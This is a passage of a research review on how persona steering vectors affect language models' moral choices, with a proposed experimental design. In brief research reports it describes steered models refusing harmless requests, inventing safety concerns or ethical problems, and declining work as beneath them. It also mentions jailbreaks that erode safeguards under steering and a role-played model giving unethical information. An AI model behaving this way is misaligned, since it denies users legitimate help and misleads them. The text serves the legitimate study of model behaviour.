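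That combination of a role with the Assistant's conduct suggests a test for moral choices. A researcher could cap the axis while adding the mercenary vector. If the model kept the mercenary's voice but no longer made the extra killings, those killings would depend on the model moving away from the Assistant character. If the killings remained, the Assistant itself might have become readier to kill, or the axis might miss part of what makes a model the Assistant. Lu and colleagues think a single direction probably does miss part of it. The test would also need a capped model without the mercenary vector, since capping alone could make a model more cautious about killing.

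### What a role keeps of the Assistant

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the Assistant remains when a model plays a role. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into a few features that often match recognisable concepts. Gemma-3-4B replied to emotional messages as the Assistant and as four characters: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. It also wrote stories in which characters expressed emotions.

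When the researchers amplified certain features, a character behaved more like the Assistant, for example by reassuring the user or offering help. On average, these features were active in 82% of the Assistant samples and 57% of the role-play samples, but almost never in the stories. Amplifying some other features made the Assistant break out of a role to comment on how it would play the part. The researchers conclude that a role adds to the Assistant rather than replacing it with an unrelated speaker.

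Danilov and colleagues also found two features that distinguish a model immersed in a character from one that describes the character from outside. One was active in 4% of the Assistant samples, 45% of the teacher samples, at least 97% of the other three characters' samples and all of the stories. Suppressing these features made the output read like the Assistant trying to portray a character. The researchers call the immersed state Immersive Simulation Mode. The Assistant sometimes entered it without a role prompt, most often when users expressed stress or anger.

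This is the best evidence here for a default that persists while the model plays a role, but it doesn't show that the default has its own moral view. The retained features concern comforting people, offering help and being an AI. They may reflect the situation as much as the speaker, because the Assistant and the four characters were all answering an upset user, while the stories had nobody to comfort. The main results come from a model with 4 billion parameters, although the researchers confirmed the key findings on Llama-3.1-8B.

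The four characters also came from prompts, and a prompt makes it explicit that the model has a part to play. A vector adds no such cue to the text, so a steered model may treat the mercenary's view less like a part. Marks and colleagues illustrate a related point about training with a child, who learns to bully if praised for bullying but learns to act if praised for playing a bully in a school play. Researchers could check whether a mercenary vector activates the immersion features, after correcting for what the vector adds to them directly, as Danilov and colleagues do in a similar measurement.

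### Does the change survive another character?

If the model chooses the extra killings only because it is playing a mercenary, giving it a different role should remove them. A researcher could keep the vector active and prompt the model to play a hospital chaplain. The right comparison is with an unsteered model given the same prompt, because a role prompt can change moral answers by itself.

*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured such changes in four large models, including GPT-4o. The researchers prompted the models with 500 personas that combined age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. They asked the models who was more to blame in 131 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum, on a scale from 1 (the poster) to 5 (the other people involved). Human ratings for each conflict averaged 3. Ideology and personality had the strongest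 effects. In GPT-4o, authoritarian-right personas blamed the poster most and libertarian-left ones least, while social class made no significant difference.

GPT-4o's average rating was 2.86 without a persona and lower with every group of personas. In LLaMA-4-Maverick and Qwen3-235B, personas raised the ratings. Part of the effect therefore seems to come from having any persona at all. A study that compared a steered chaplain with an unsteered Assistant could not separate this general effect from the effect of the vector.

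Suppose, for illustration, that the mercenary vector raises the Assistant's rate of killing from 20% to 40%, a shift of 0.98 in log-odds, and that an unsteered chaplain kills the leader in 5% of answers. If the vector changes how the model weighs the options in every role, the same shift should raise the chaplain's rate to about 12%. If the rate stays near 5% across many dilemmas, the effect probably depends on the role.

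A rate of 12% would be harder to interpret. The vector may have changed how the model weighs considerations in both roles, or it may have overridden the prompt, so that the model answers as a mercenary while calling itself a chaplain. Asking the model about its name and past, as Lu and colleagues did, would help to show which character is answering. Its replies wouldn't be conclusive, because their judge model also found answers in which a model called itself an AI while showing some of the role's traits.

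Telling a model to drop the act and say what it really thinks may not show whether its judgement has changed, because the request could produce another character instead of an out-of-character answer. Lu and colleagues found that pressing a model to reflect on its own nature tended to move it away from the Assistant persona.

### What is right and what would you do?

An actor playing the mercenary can say "I'd kill him" and, if the script asks for it, "I know it's wrong". A researcher can therefore ask the steered model both whether it would kill the leader and whether killing him is right. If steering changes only the first answer, the model is probably enacting a character without revising its judgement of the killing. *Principled Under Pressure* found that even unsteered models can show a gap between the two answers, so the researcher has to check whether steering widens it.

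A change in both answers is less informative, because we would expect it whether the model now weighs the lives differently or is playing a mercenary who believes that killing the leader is right. The test can therefore provide evidence against an evaluative effect more easily than for one.

The researcher should ask the two questions in separate conversations, because a question can change which character the model enacts. Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position on the Assistant Axis. Practical questions and requests for explanations moved the model back toward the Assistant. In the insider-trading conversation without capping, Qwen began by giving unethical information, but after enough ordinary questions it refused to help with a fake passport about half the time, even though nobody had told it to stop playing the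 broker. A sober question about ethics might likewise move the model out of the mercenary character, so that a different character gives the answer.

### Verdicts about other people

Moral judgements normally apply to other people as well as to oneself. A researcher could give the model a story in which a police officer kills the leader to save the hostages, then ask whether the officer acted wrongly. The model would then have no role in the story, and having a role can strongly affect its verdict.

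Liu and colleagues showed this with 100 of their personas. GPT-4o gave an average rating of 2.72 as an outside judge. When told to imagine being the post's author, it shifted blame to the others, and the rating rose to 3.30. When told to imagine being the author's opponent, the rating fell to 1.82. LLaMA-4-Maverick's rating was 3.83 as the author and 2.28 as the opponent. Reversing the order of the two actions changed the ratings by only 0.13 in GPT-4o and 0.34 in LLaMA-4-Maverick, so a preference for the action listed first or second can't explain most of the difference.

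The facts of each conflict stayed the same, but the model assigned blame differently depending on the role it had to play. This is a clear case of enactment, even though the model expressed it as a moral rating. If a mercenary vector changes what the model would do itself but not its verdict on the police officer, its own choices may also have changed because it was enacting a character.

If the verdict on the officer changes too, the change may still be a persona effect. Most of Liu and colleagues' ratings were verdicts on strangers, and the personas changed those as well. A character with strict political views applies them to everyone. Third-person verdicts can therefore show that a change isn't limited to the model's own part in the story, but the model may still be enacting a character when it gives them.

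### Predictions and unrelated moral questions

An actor playing a mercenary still knows that most people would hesitate to kill. Researchers could ask the steered model to predict what a typical person or a committed pacifist would do about the gang leader. Correct predictions would show that it can still represent choices that differ from its own. If it expects the pacifist to kill too, the vector may have produced a general preference for the violent option or damaged the model's understanding of people. Sun and Zhang's separate vectors for the model's own altruism and for its expectations of others suggest that the two can change by different amounts.

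Unrelated moral questions are more useful for distinguishing the two effects, because each effect should produce a different pattern of answers. If the model now gives more weight to saving lives than to keeping rules, it should also be more willing to break a promise in order to take an injured stranger to hospital, but it has no reason to become more willing to lie for money. A model playing a mercenary might ignore the stranger and lie for a fee. The researcher would have to write down both predictions before seeing the answers, since it is easy to imagine a mercenary who fits any result.

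Questions with no moral content also help distinguish enacting a character from revising a judgement. A model that claims to have served in a foreign war, prefers cheap whisky and distrusts officers has taken on a character. Changes like these make it more likely that the character also explains the killings. But they don't rule out a revised judgement, because a model can enact a character thoroughly and revise its judgement at the same time.

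### Reasons and morally relevant details

A judgement about the gang leader should depend on facts that matter morally, such as how many hostages he holds. The researcher can ask the same question with one hostage and with fifty, and compare the log-odds of killing:

sensitivity = log-odds(killing | 50 hostages) − log-odds(killing | 1 hostage)

The table gives invented results for an unsteered model and two steered ones.

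| Model | Kills with 1 hostage | Kills with 50 hostages | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 10% | 25% | 1.10 |
| Steered, case A | 25% | 50% | 1.10 |
| Steered, case B | 12% | 60% | 2.40 |

In case A, the model has become more likely to choose killing by the same amount in both versions, and the number of hostages matters no more than before. Sauter and Schirmer's vectors produced roughly this pattern with added context. In case B, the number matters much more, as we would expect if the model gave the hostages' lives greater weight. Other details should matter too. If the leader has surrendered, killing him no longer saves anyone, so a model that gives weight to the hostages' lives should stop choosing it. A model crudely imitating a mercenary might still choose to kill him, or might respond to the size of the payment and ignore the number of hostages.

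Case B still doesn't rule out a persona effect, because the model might be playing a mercenary who cares strongly about hostages. But to attribute the pattern to the character, we would have to assume that the character has exactly the same weights that the evaluative explanation attributes to the model. If the sensitivity also persists under the chaplain prompt, the mercenary role can explain little of it.

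Arguments test the model's response to reasons more directly, but a character can also affect how easily someone changes their mind. In a study by Liu and colleagues, personas that disagreed debated each other for up to five rounds, and those with low openness or agreeableness reached agreement less often. A steered model might therefore keep its choice because it is playing someone stubborn, or change it because it is playing someone eager to please. A better measure is how much more the choice moves after a relevant argument than after an irrelevant one of the same length, since a character who was merely stubborn or eager to please would respond the same way to both.

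### When the character is defined by a moral view

All these tests assume that we can describe the character separately from the moral judgement. For example, we can describe a mercenary by his work and his past, then ask what he thinks of killing the leader. Some researchers define personas by their moral views instead, so the character and the judgement can't be separated.

Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, studied where three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters encode 14 personas. Five were people who subscribe to virtue ethics, cultural relativism, deontology, utilitarianism or moral nihilism. For each persona, they gave the models 300 statements that such a person would agree with and 300 that did not match. The activations for matching and non-matching statements differed most in the last third of the layers.

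The researchers then looked for the numbers in the last-layer activation of Llama3-8B that were most closely associated with each persona. All five ethical personas shared 719 of the 4,096 numbers, or about 17.6%. The four political personas shared 9.4%, and the five personality traits shared 7.6%. Between 0.4% and 1.4% of the numbers were specific to any one ethical persona. Cintas and colleagues conclude that the same parts of the activation contribute to several ethical views. The overlap may also arise because all five sets of statements discuss right and wrong. Xu and Sun's Kantian and utilitarian vectors also overlapped heavily.

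These results cannot show whether the models represent a utilitarian character or a utilitarian evaluation. A statement that the best action is the one that produces the most well-being both describes the persona and gives its moral view. If a vector built from such statements made a model choose to kill the gang leader to save more lives, the model would be both acting as the utilitarian and judging as one. The models also only read the statements, without having to answer as anyone, so the activations may represent a view that the models recognise in a text. Cintas and colleagues did not steer with the activations they found, and they leave open whether these cause a model to express the persona.

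Separating the influence of a character from that of its moral view requires characters who differ only in their moral views. A researcher could describe one mercenary who never breaks a rule and another who cares only about consequences, then do the same for two chaplains. Comparing the mercenaries with the chaplains would show the influence of the character, and comparing the rule-followers with the consequentialists would show the influence of the moral view.

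## Do different personas share one representation of what is good?

A mercenary and a hospital chaplain would disagree about whether to kill the gang leader. A model that plays both might compute their preferences separately, or it might use a single direction in its activations to mark whichever option the current character favours. If the characters share a direction, researchers could change an option's score along it without changing the character. They could also check whether a persona vector changes these scores or only the model's voice. Gilg and colleagues looked for such a direction in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, using choices between tasks, such as solving a maths problem or writing a story, rather than moral dilemmas.

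### From choices to a preference vector

The researchers collected 6,000 tasks, among them real user requests, competition maths and harmful requests. They showed the model two tasks at a time and told it to choose one and complete it. From these choices they estimated a utility for each task, a single number μ for how strongly the model prefers it. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier online report from the same project, gives the rule that links utilities to choices:

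P(the model chooses A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two tasks have equal utilities, the model picks each half the time, and if one task's utility is higher by 1, the model picks it 84% of the time. The researchers fit the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. Although 6,000 tasks form about 18 million pairs, the researchers need to test only a small share of them. The earlier report used about 15 comparisons per task, and its utilities correlated at 0.94 with those from repeated runs.

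The researchers then gave the model each task by itself, recorded the activation h around the end of the user's message, and trained a linear probe, w·h + b, to predict the task's utility. The direction w is the preference vector. Because the model sees only one task at a time, the probe must rely on information about the task itself rather than the outcome of a comparison.

### Three conditions for an evaluative representation

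A probe can predict a model's preferences without detecting how the model evaluates anything. For example, Gemma prefers maths problems, so a probe that only recognised maths problems would get many utilities roughly right. Gilg and colleagues therefore set three conditions for calling a representation evaluative. It must mean the same thing across tasks that have little else in common, its score for a task must change when the model's preference for that task changes, and altering it must change the model's choices.

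The evidence for a consistent meaning comes mostly from the probe's predictions. On new tasks, these correlated with the utilities at 0.867 in Gemma and 0.943 in Qwen. On whole topics left out of the training data, the correlations were still 0.834 and 0.872. Both probes beat a baseline that used a text encoder, a separate model that represents a text's content as a vector, but a weak encoder would make that baseline too easy to beat. In the earlier report, a small encoder reached only 0.35 on unfamiliar topics. A much larger one, tested later, came close to the 0.63 obtained from a version of Gemma that had not yet been trained as an assistant. Content alone therefore predicts a fair share of the model's preferences.

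The probe's scores also followed changes in Gemma's preferences. A prompt such as "You adore cheese" changed both Gemma's choices and the probe's scores for tasks about cheese. Across such tasks, the two changes correlated at about 0.95. A subtler test changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography of the character. In 36 of 40 comparisons, the probe ranked the task that matched the changed sentence first out of 50.

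The researchers ran a harder test with an evil persona. They paired 500 harmful tasks with harmless tasks on the same topics, added an answer that fulfilled each request, and recorded the probe's score at the end of each answer. The table shows the average score for the harmful tasks minus the average for the harmless ones.

| What the probe reads | As the Assistant | As the evil persona |
|---|---|---|
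| Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Given the same conversations, the encoder still scored the harmful tasks lower, so the text alone, as this encoder represents it, doesn't explain why Gemma's scores reversed. But that reversal was the strongest of four results. In Qwen, and at the end of the user's message in both models, the gap narrowed without reversing.

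### Steering one option's tokens

To test the effect on choices, the researchers added the preference vector to the tokens of one task in the prompt and subtracted it from the tokens of the other:

h′ = h + c·r·u for each token of task A

h′ = h − c·r·u for each token of task B

Here u is w rescaled to length 1, r is the average activation norm at that layer, and c is the dose. Persona steering is usually applied to every token of the answer, so it can change the voice directly. This design applies steering of equal size to the two tasks and none to the answer.

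This intervention, at layer 23, raised how often Gemma chose the first task from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The vector worked almost as well when one task was harmful and the other harmless. The researchers chose 0.06 as the maximum steering strength after seeing the results, so they call the range exploratory. In the earlier report, a probe from layer 31 had shifted Gemma's choices by only about 17 percentage points. In later tests, steering worked best between layers 17 and 26.

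Steering only one of the two tasks had about half the effect of steering both. When both tasks were harmless, subtracting the vector from one could make Gemma avoid it completely, but adding the vector did little to make Gemma favour it, perhaps because Gemma already rated most harmless tasks highly.

A reader of the earlier report suggested that the vector might represent what the text will be about next, rather than any valuation. The author replied that the probe was trained on single tasks, not on choices between them. But even with that training, steering could still work by making one task more prominent.

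Another experiment by Gilg and colleagues is better evidence against the explanation that the vector marks what to write about next. They gave Gemma long business requests that contained an ethical problem, such as a finance director tipping off a friend about an unannounced takeover. Adding the vector to the passage with the problem made Gemma less likely to point it out. When they subtracted the vector from the corresponding passage in harmless versions of the requests, Gemma reported a problem that didn't exist in 49% of its answers, compared with 2% when they subtracted it from a neutral passage. If the explanation were right, subtracting the vector should have made Gemma mention the passage less. The experiment used only nine scenarios with five answers each, but it is the closest thing in the study to a moral evaluation.

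Some directions that seem to mean "good" do not control choices in this way. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) found a direction in Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the model expects its current approach to succeed. Steering the model along this direction made it more confident and less likely to correct itself. But steering an option's tokens in the user's message along the same direction did not make the model choose that option more often. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the direction represents the model's confidence in what it is doing rather than how desirable an option is.

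### Marking an option without changing a word

When a steered model deliberates over a dilemma in writing, it may then respond to its own words. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, ruled this out. They built a vector from passages about pleasant and unpleasant states, such as contentment and dread. Without any steering, the model then wrote about two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They had the model process the same text again, adding the vector only to the passages about one zone. Then they switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it wanted to continue in.

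The visible text was identical in every condition, so steering could affect the choice only through the stored results of the model's earlier computation, which it uses as it writes. The researchers measured how much a steered reading changed the log-odds of choosing the steered zone over the other, compared with an unsteered reading.

Positive steering made the model favour the steered zone, negative steering made it avoid the zone, and the effect grew with steering strength. Random directions had much smaller effects, centred near zero. The result was robust in five of the seven models but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B. The failure in Gemma is surprising, because Gilg and colleagues could control that model's choices almost completely. However, the two studies derived their vectors from different material, and Berg and Kaiser steered Gemma at layer 31, outside the range of layers where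 the preference vector worked best.

In their study, the effect was about as large when the passages described another person's visit to the zone. The steering also changed the model's predictions of which zone a newcomer would choose. The model therefore seems to have treated the added valence as a property of the zone, not as a memory of how it had felt there. Similarly, a judgement about killing the gang leader should attach to the act, whoever carries it out.

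### One vector, several personas

Gilg and colleagues then prompted Gemma to play six characters with different preferences: a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI called Aura that believes it has experiences, and the evil persona, a cruel man called Damien Kross. They estimated a separate set of utilities for each character.

The Assistant's probe, applied to Gemma's activations while it played the evil persona, predicted the evil persona's utilities with a correlation of 0.243. A probe that tracked only what the Assistant likes would have done slightly worse than chance, because the two characters' utilities correlated at −0.146. For all 42 ordered pairs among the seven characters, including the Assistant, the first character's probe predicted the second's utilities better than the first character's own utilities did, so the probe must track something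 that changes with the character.

A correlation of 0.243 is still weak, since it accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. It also seems to depend on the details of the method. The earlier report found a correlation of −0.16 for a character with the same name, using a different set of tasks and a slightly different position in the text.

Steering gave a much clearer result. When the researchers applied the Assistant's vector to the options' tokens for all six characters, the average probability of choosing the favoured task rose from about 5% to about 95%. The smallest change for any character was 81 percentage points.

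In open-ended text, the vector's effect depended on the persona. Steering at a dose of 0.03 raised the evil persona's rating for evilness from 3.14 to 4.9 on a scale that starts at 1, but the Assistant's rating stayed near 1. The same vector made the contrarian more contrarian. If the vector represented cruelty or harm, it should have made the Assistant crueller too. Some of the increase in the evil persona's rating may come from fewer refusals. The researchers say the prompts contained nothing to refuse, but in one example Gemma refused to answer as the evil persona when asked what makes a meaningful life, and steering removed the refusal.

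These results suggest that the preference vector represents what the current character favours rather than a fixed view of what is good. A higher score for killing the gang leader would therefore fit either a persona effect or an evaluative effect, but a pure style change should leave the score unchanged. The steering results also show that a researcher can change what a character chooses without changing the character's description.

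### More than obeying the persona prompt

Gilg and colleagues give six arguments that the vector does more than make the model follow its persona prompt more closely, although closer obedience would also explain why the vector amplifies whichever character is active. The most convincing argument comes from pairs with one harmful and one harmless task. If the vector only increased obedience to the prompt, adding it anywhere should have pushed the evil persona towards the harmful task. But Gemma chose the harmless task when the researchers added the vector to that task's tokens, even though its prompt told it to enjoy cruelty.

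When the evil persona's description was moved to an earlier message, steering both tasks still changed the probability of choosing the favoured one from 10% to 90%, compared with 6% to 94% when the description was beside the tasks. Some prompts gave no clear instruction to obey. For example, a character who loves maths and hates cheese has no rule for a maths problem about cheese, yet the probe's scores still followed Gemma's choices.

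The researchers found further evidence by testing 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each trained to have a particular character without a prompt. A probe from the ordinary Llama predicted every version's preferences better than the ordinary Llama's own preferences did. For example, the preferences of a version trained to hide malice behind helpful advice correlated at −0.14 with the ordinary Llama's preferences, but at 0.25 with the probe's predictions.

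The remaining two arguments are that the probe was trained on choices made without any persona prompt, and that the vector strongly affects the Assistant, which has no persona prompt. Gemma refused harmless requests and invented safety concerns when the vector was subtracted, and turned down work as beneath it when the vector was added, so it wasn't obeying the user in either case. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence doesn't exclude every explanation based on following instructions or on one task becoming more prominent.

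### How much the personas share

Probes transfer only partially between personas. When a probe was trained on one character's choices and applied to another character's activations, with neither being the Assistant, its predictions correlated at 0.67 with the first character's preferences and at 0.43 with the second's. If a probe were trained on a chaplain's choices and applied to a mercenary's activations, its predictions would probably still match the chaplain's preferences more closely than the mercenary's.

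The probes' errors resembled the mathematician's preferences slightly more than the Assistant's. If one agent with preferences like the Assistant's were playing every character, the errors should have leaned towards the Assistant in particular. So what the characters share doesn't look like a hidden default, although the test could only have detected a default that resembled a character in the set.

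The evidence for a shared representation is weaker in larger models. Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist, so that the character was in its weights. The ordinary model's probe scored −0.10 when predicting the sadist's preferences, and the sadist's probe scored 0.05 when predicting the ordinary model's, though each predicted its own model's preferences well. Training may have given the sadist a partly separate way of representing preferences. They also suggest that smaller models may have to fit several characters' preferences into a shared space.

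Steering failed in Qwen too. Although the probe predicted preferences even better than in Gemma, the largest change in choices at a dose of 0.05 was 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. Larger doses, up to 2, changed choices by only 5 to 17 points, and the effect did not rise steadily with the dose. This was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks. Qwen-3.5-122B also uses only some of its components to process each token, and steering along a single direction tends to work less well in such models.

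Gemma also doesn't need the preference vector to choose. When the researchers removed that direction from every token at a given layer, 98% to 99% of the choices stayed the same. Removing a random direction left only 75% to 96% unchanged, which is odd because a random direction normally accounts for only a tiny part of an activation. Gemma probably spreads the information behind a choice over many directions, so the vector can reliably influence the choice without being the only direction that represents it.

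### From tasks to moral verdicts

Preferring a task is different from judging an action, since a model could dislike writing about a killing and still judge the killing justified. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) provide the nearest evidence on moral judgements in *Persona Perspectives*. They trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B, without a persona, to distinguish acceptable actions, such as truthfully telling a supervisor that one is ill, from unacceptable ones, such as lying about it. They then prompted the model to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican.

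The probes remained highly accurate on ordinary actions under both personas, but their readings differed between personas on 300 actions concerning disputed topics such as abortion and gun ownership. For actions that conservatives would be expected to endorse, the median probability of "acceptable" was 3% to 21% under the liberal persona, depending on the probe, and 67% to 97% under the conservative one. We would expect this if both personas share a direction for moral acceptability but disputed actions fall at different points along it under each persona. But Kozlowski and colleagues did not steer with these probes, so the readings don't show that the direction causes the model's verdicts.

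They conclude instead that a persona rearranges the relations between concepts. Without a prompt, whether a word leaned liberal or conservative had almost no correlation with whether it leaned good or bad. Under the liberal persona, words that leaned liberal also tended to lean good, with a correlation of 0.75. Under the conservative persona, the correlation was about as strong but reversed. These relations also helped to predict the side effects of steering. When two concepts were more closely aligned under one persona, pushing the model along one had a larger effect on its ratings for the other. The same steering vector could therefore change the judgements of a mercenary persona and a chaplain persona by different amounts, even at the same strength.

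Shi's study of rules and consequences shows that a direction can predict moral verdicts without controlling them. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe identified the correct verdict on every benchmark question. Steering along the probe's direction raised the log-odds of "acceptable" by 1.11 on rule-framed questions but lowered them by 0.41 on consequence-framed ones, although "acceptable" was correct for both.

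### Carrying the method over to a dilemma

A moral version of the experiment would use judgements about actions. Each item would describe a situation and one action, for example "A gang is holding hostages, and you kill its leader." The unsteered Assistant would read two items at a time and choose the more acceptable action. The researcher would calculate utilities from these choices, train a probe to predict them from single items, and test it on new kinds of dilemma. The more acceptable action should break a rule in half the pairs and involve force in half, because otherwise the probe might learn to recognise rule-breaking or violence instead of acceptability. The researcher should also test whether the preference vector from the task experiment predicts the same utilities. If it does, that would suggest that the model represents liking a task and approving of an action in a similar way.

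The researcher would then present the gang-leader dilemma with fixed wording, add the new vector to the tokens of "kill the leader", subtract it from those of "spare the leader", and stop applying it before the model answers. The two options need about the same number of tokens, because a longer option would be steered more in total. The controls would be a neutral sentence of the same length and a random direction.

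Each dilemma also has to appear with its options in both orders, because part of what the model stores about a choice is only whether the option came first or second. Gilg and colleagues had Gemma choose between two tasks while replacing its activation at the end of the user's message with one from a conversation that listed the same tasks in the opposite order. This reversed Gemma's choice in about 84% of cases, and in 31% when the tasks in the two conversations were unrelated.

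Repeating the test while the model plays a mercenary and a chaplain would show whether the vector moves both characters' moral choices. None of the personas in these studies came from a steering vector, however, so the researcher would also have to add the mercenary vector v and measure how the two options score. Let h_k and h_s be the average activations over the tokens for killing and sparing. If the researcher adds αv to every token, the difference between the scores at that layer is

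w·(h_k + αv) − w·(h_s + αv) = w·h_k − w·h_s

The added vector cancels out of the difference between the two options, which avoids the circularity of reading a probe after steering. If that difference changes at a higher layer, the layers in between must have processed the two options differently.

If the difference shifts towards killing as the model chooses killing more often, the mercenary vector has probably changed how the model evaluates the options. The tests of enactment are needed to determine whether the new evaluation lasts only as long as the role. If the choices change but the difference doesn't, the vector may be acting directly on the answer, or on an evaluation that the probe doesn't detect.

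The researcher could then keep the mercenary vector active and push the options' tokens the other way until the difference returns to its original value. If the model still talked like a mercenary but no longer made the extra killings, this would show that its voice and its evaluation could be separated. If the killings continued, the result would be harder to interpret, because Gemma made almost the same task choices without its preference vector.

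## What would an experiment that tells the three effects apart look like?

Suppose a mercenary vector makes an open-weight model of about 8 billion parameters choose to kill the gang leader more often. A researcher wants to know whether the vector made the model play a mercenary, changed how it weighs the options, or only damaged it. The study below combines Sauter and Schirmer's measurement of moral choices with the stricter controls of Xu and Sun. Its item counts, steering strengths and results are invented, except where a sentence names a source.

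### The interventions

The researcher builds the mercenary vector with the standard method, using questions about food, travel and work. The researcher avoids questions about killing or rules because the vector could then encode the moral choices themselves, and a shift in the model's answers to the dilemmas would be little evidence about the effect of the character.

| Condition | Purpose |
|---|---|
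| Mercenary vector at doses of ±0.05, ±0.1 and ±0.2 | The intervention under test |
| Hospital chaplain vector, same recipe and doses | Shows what a rival character's vector does |
| Acceptability vector, added to one option's tokens and subtracted from the other's | Causes an evaluative effect on purpose |
| 100 random directions at a dose of 0.1 | Show what any push of that size does |
| Prompt describing the mercenary, without a vector | Causes a persona effect on purpose |
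| Chaplain prompt, with and without the mercenary vector | Shows whether a shift survives a change of role |

The mercenary prompt and the acceptability vector are positive controls. If the prompt doesn't change the model's choices, these dilemmas probably can't reveal a persona effect. The acceptability vector might also fail, as the preference vector of Gilg and colleagues did in their largest model, and then finding no evaluative effect would be only weak evidence against one.

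The prompt also shows in which dilemmas a mercenary, as the model imagines one, would break the rule. If the vector changes the model's answers to the same dilemmas as the prompt and no others, it is probably bringing out the same character.

Testing 100 random directions by sampling 60 answers to each of 215 dilemmas would require 1.29 million answers. In four of the six question forms, however, a single token gives the answer, so the researcher can read its probability directly, which takes 86,000 readings. For a fair comparison, the researcher then needs to score the mercenary vector on the same four forms.

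### Choosing the items

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, ask whether steering changes only what it should, a property they call specificity. They divide it into three kinds. General specificity means that steering preserves unrelated abilities, and control specificity means that it preserves closely related behaviour. Robust specificity means that it also preserves this related behaviour in unfamiliar or adversarial conditions.

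Researchers steered four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. In Llama-3.1-8B, a simple difference vector did this without a significant loss of general ability. The model's safety score on plainly harmful requests fell only from 0.97 to 0.93. But when a jailbreak (text written to get round a model's safeguards) preceded the harmful request, the score fell from 0.55 to 0.27. Jailbreaks had moved the activations for harmful requests closer to those for harmless ones, so steering towards compliance affected both.

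A moral study could miss damage in the same way if all its clear-cut cases were plainly worded. The researcher therefore presents each case twice, once plainly and once inside a story that makes the wrong option sound reasonable.

| Item set | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous dilemmas, low rate of rule-breaking | 215 | Killing the gang leader to save the hostages |
| Ambiguous dilemmas, high rate of rule-breaking | 215 | Breaking a promise in order to help an injured stranger |
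| Clear-cut moral cases, plain and disguised | 100 | Stopping for a pedestrian |
| Non-moral choices | 100 | Taking the train or the bus |
| Factual questions about the dilemmas | 200 | Which person leads the gang? |

Half the ambiguous dilemmas should be ones where the model breaks the rule by acting, and half ones where it breaks the rule by not acting. Otherwise a vector that only makes the model more likely to act would look like one that weakens its adherence to rules.

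In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Julia Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of morally relevant considerations. A model may have seen well-known test questions, and commentary on them, in its training data, so Haas and colleagues recommend new questions, written so that the model cannot simply guess what people want to hear. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, describes the paper and quotes one of its co-authors, the philosopher Joshua May.

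They also recommend varying both morally relevant and morally irrelevant details of each question. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, whereas the day of the week makes no difference. In the gang-leader dilemma, the researcher can vary the number of hostages and the weekday, and only the number should affect the judgement.

Haas and colleagues cite a case in which models gave opposite answers to the same questions, depending on whether they chose from a list or replied briefly in their own words. The researcher should therefore use both formats. Haas and colleagues also warn that norms vary between cultures, so a case should count as clear-cut only if raters from several countries agree on it.

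*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) criticises the field's reliance on ready-made scenarios in which the moral features are already pointed out. An example is a scenario that gives the rule "Do not kill" and a list of two options. Some of the new dilemmas should mention the hostages only in passing, among details about the building and the weather, so that the model has to pick them out.

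### How many dilemmas?

The study may need to show that a vector does *not* change choices, for instance to establish that it changes only style. If the researcher treats an average shift of less than 5 percentage points as negligible, an equivalence test has to rule out average shifts of 5 points or more in either direction.

The number of dilemmas depends mostly on how much the shift varies between them. If steering adds 40 points in one dilemma and removes 20 in another, a few dilemmas say little about the average. Assume a standard deviation of 0.25, or 25 points. The required number is

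n = [(1.645 + 1.282) × 0.25 / 0.05]² ≈ 215

The value 1.645 sets the error rate of each one-sided test at 5%. The value 1.282 allows a 10% risk of failure on each side, which gives the study an 80% chance of success if the true shift is zero. The study would need only 78 dilemmas if the standard deviation were 0.15, but 420 if it were 0.35, so the researcher should first estimate the standard deviation on other items. If the true shift is 2 points rather than zero, the study needs about 430 dilemmas, because the true shift is closer to the limit.

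The next table shows how precise smaller studies would be with the same standard deviation of 0.25. A study passes the equivalence test only if its whole 90% confidence interval lies within 5 points of zero.

| Dilemmas | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 8 | ±17 points |
| 10 | ±14.5 points |
| 32 | ±7.5 points |
| 215 | ±2.8 points |

Xu and Sun used eight held-out dilemmas in their main experiment and 32 in their largest analysis, and Shi used ten pairs of conflicting questions. With this much variation, all of these samples are too small to establish that a shift is within 5 points of zero, even if the measured average were exactly zero.

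Xu and Sun could still establish equivalence with eight dilemmas because they compared two vectors with each other, and the difference between the vectors' effects varied little from one dilemma to the next. Their confidence intervals imply that this difference had a standard deviation of only about 0.04 to 0.05. The difference between steered and unsteered choices is likely to vary more.

### Why more answers are not more dilemmas

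Sixty answers to each of ten dilemmas make 600 answers, but they don't carry as much information as 600 answers to different dilemmas. Answers to the same dilemma resemble one another, because they depend on the same story. If any two of them have a correlation of r, the effective number of independent answers is

N_eff = N / [1 + (m − 1)r]

where N is the total and m is the number of answers per dilemma. With r = 0.3, the 600 answers are worth 600/18.7, or about 32. An analysis that treats them as independent will produce a standard error more than four times too small.

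Collecting more answers per dilemma reduces sampling noise, but the benefit soon becomes small. With 60 answers before steering and 60 after, the noise in one dilemma's shift is about 8 points. Removing all of it would lower the standard deviation from 25 points to 23.7 and the required number of dilemmas from 215 to 193.

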